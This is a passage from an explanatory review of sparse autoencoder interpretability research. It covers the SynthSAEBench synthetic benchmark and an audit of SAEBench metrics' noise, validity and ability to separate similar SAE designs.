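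These directions overlap much more than those in SynthSAEBench. On average, the cosine similarity between a feature and the one most similar to it is about 0.36, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. This greater overlap may help explain why three designs failed, but not why TopK succeeded.

### Auditing the benchmarks

SynthSAEBench also makes it possible to check the tests that researchers use on language models. In his 2026 audit, Chanin examined six of SAEBench's metrics and listed five properties that a good one should have:

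- It gives higher scores to SAEs that are closer to the truth.
- Its score rises as an SAE trains.
- It gives nearly the same score when only the random seed changes.
- It separates different SAEs by more than its score fluctuates during training.
- It ranks SAEs the same way under settings that should be interchangeable.

To measure noise, Chanin ran each test five times on one of Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs, changing only the seed. If a test's scores have a standard deviation of s across those runs, two SAEs tested once each must differ by about 3.93s for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

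For the comparison with the truth, he trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic model, covering five designs at seven values of L0. He added three deliberately damaged SAEs and an "oracle" with 4,096 of the true features. He then built synthetic versions of the tests. A probing task, for example, might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is present.

The correlations in the table are between SAEs' ranks on the test and their ranks by how similar their directions are to the true features. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

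| Metric | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, original version | 0.035 with one latent | 0.48 to 0.87 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets | 0.004 with one latent | No separate figure |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.004 | Not testable |
| Automated interpretability | 0.016 | Not testable |
| SCR | 0.031 with 10 latents | 0.65 with 10 latents, −0.15 with 100, −0.64 with 500 |
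| TPP | About 0.04 with 10 latents | −0.03 with 10 latents, 0.46 with 100, 0.60 with 500 |

Automated interpretability needs real text and RAVEL needs a language model to edit, so neither has a synthetic version. The larger probing test was developed from the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, and Chanin found it the most reliable of the six.

TPP did worst. With 10 latents, its score had no relation to the truth. With 20 latents, SAEBench's main setting, the smallest reliable difference between scores was about 0.063, which is larger than the Gemma Scope SAE's average score of 0.045. TPP also correlated better with the truth on features too rare for the SAEs to have learned, where a good metric should show no relation.

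The case against SCR is more mixed. With 10 latents, it tracked the ground truth about as well as sparse probing did, and the correlation stayed positive up to 20. But the oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 50 or more latents, better SAEs tended to get worse scores. Chanin also tested three variants of the synthetic model, and SCR's correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across them. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, so that range is weaker evidence than it looks. Two unrelated rankings of five items have a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, nearly half the time.

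TPP and SCR also had problems when tested on SAEs trained on a real language model. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and tested them at 28 points in training. TPP scores fell over training for all four SAEs when the test removed 50 or more latents, and SCR scores fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even with 10 latents. Chanin treats a falling score as a sign of a bad metric, since it implies that training makes an SAE worse. But absorption does increase with training, so part of the decline could reflect SAEs actually getting worse.

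The metrics that passed also miss errors in the decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so each latent fired as before but wrote the wrong direction. The scores on both probing tests and automated interpretability hardly changed, while RAVEL's fell from 0.70 to 0.29. Probing and automated interpretability use only the encoder, so they don't measure whether the dictionary's directions are correct.

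A separate control with random weights and the original L0 scored 0.74 on the original probing test and 0.69 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.86 and 0.79 for the trained SAE. Much of the trained SAE's score on these tests therefore doesn't require learned features. According to Chanin's summary, Korznikov and colleagues report random baselines that match trained SAEs on probing, automated interpretability and causal editing. The two results may differ because the studies used different baselines.

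### Telling similar SAEs apart

Even a valid metric may not be precise enough to compare designs. Chanin took four deliberately very different SAEs and divided the spread between their average scores by the typical fluctuation within one training run. The ratio was about 14 for squared reconstruction error, 5 to 7 for the larger probing test, 2.6 for RAVEL disentanglement and 1.8 for automated interpretability.

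He then trained four closely related Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably separated the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the others, including SCR with 10 latents and the original probing test with one latent, the best variant changed with each seed. The metrics gave broadly similar rankings of the very different SAEs (average correlation 0.44), but their rankings of the similar ones were almost uncorrelated (0.08).

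Reconstruction error distinguishes SAEs more clearly than the other metrics do, which helps explain why researchers rely on it. But in the synthetic experiments, where it clearly distinguished matching pursuit from Matryoshka, it ranked the worse dictionary higher.

### Whether synthetic results carry over

All these experiments with known features assume that the linear representation and sparsity hypotheses hold. A language model may represent some concepts differently, for example as points on a circle. The experimenter also chooses how many features there are, how often they occur and how they are related, and nobody knows the right values for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge all of this and add that real networks may contain structure that no one has thought to include.

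The SynthSAEBench paper defends the benchmark as a minimum requirement because SAEs assume that features are linear, and a design that fails when this assumption holds is unlikely to work when it doesn't. The paper also argues that its synthetic model reproduces patterns already seen in language models, including Matryoshka SAEs' strong test results despite poor reconstruction and the advantage of ordinary classifiers over SAE probes.

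The first argument is convincing for failures, because if no design recovers the features perfectly in these conditions, departures from linearity can't be the only reason that SAEs fall short. The test is still demanding in one respect. The SAEs have a quarter as many latents as there are features, so a latent can reduce reconstruction error by partly covering features that have no latent of their own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this as part of the problem to solve, since real SAEs probably face it too.

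The argument doesn't work for rankings, because the order of two designs can depend on the experimenter's choices. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that ReLU SAEs matched the true directions better than any other design when they made the strength of each feature vary much more, but they don't know why. TopK's success and BatchTopK's failure in the other synthetic test also suggest that the ranking depends on how the data are made.

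The second argument is partly circular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite agreement with SAEBench as evidence that their model is realistic, and the audit then uses that model to judge SAEBench's metrics. Chanin worked on SAEBench, *Sparse but Wrong*, SynthSAEBench and the audit, so they are not independent lines of evidence. The measurements of noise and of scores during training avoid this circularity because they come from SAEs trained on real language models.

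### Which reversals hold up

Matryoshka's advantage over BatchTopK, despite its worse reconstruction, is the best supported of the reversals. Chanin did not audit the absorption test, because it diagnoses one specific failure, not overall quality, but random variation is unlikely to explain Matryoshka's tenfold reduction in absorption. Matryoshka's nested loss also recovered the true features in the small toy dataset and SynthSAEBench. RAVEL's disentanglement score provides some further support because it has little noise, although nobody has checked it against known features.

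Matryoshka's other leads are weaker evidence that its dictionary is better, and its lead on TPP is almost no evidence at all. On SCR, a 30% lead over a score of 0.26 would be about 0.08, which is well above the noise, but many imperfect SAEs also scored higher than a perfect one on that test. In the experiments on Qwen3-8B, Matryoshka led the next-best design on single-latent probing by 3.3 percentage points at one L0 and 4.3 at the other. The smallest reliable difference for that test is about 3.5 points on Gemma Scope, so only the second lead exceeds it.

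The evidence for P-annealing's advantage over Gated SAEs on absorption is weaker, because it comes from a single test that the audit did not cover, and SynthSAEBench includes neither design. The evidence for ReLU's first place on single-latent probing at high L0 is weaker still, because the original probing test was noisy.

The ranking of TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU remains unresolved. In the later comparison of TopK and JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B, RAVEL was the only audited metric with differences clearly larger than its noise. Those differences favoured JumpReLU at one layer and TopK at the other.

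The audit also weakens some evidence for the 2024 designs, because SCR and TPP are two of the four SAEBench tests, apart from loss recovered, on which they all beat ReLU. They still do better on the other two, absorption and RAVEL, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU also beat ReLU on SynthSAEBench in its standard setting. The audit doesn't affect the finding that ReLU is more reproducible between training runs, which comes from comparing dictionaries directly, without any of the audited metrics.
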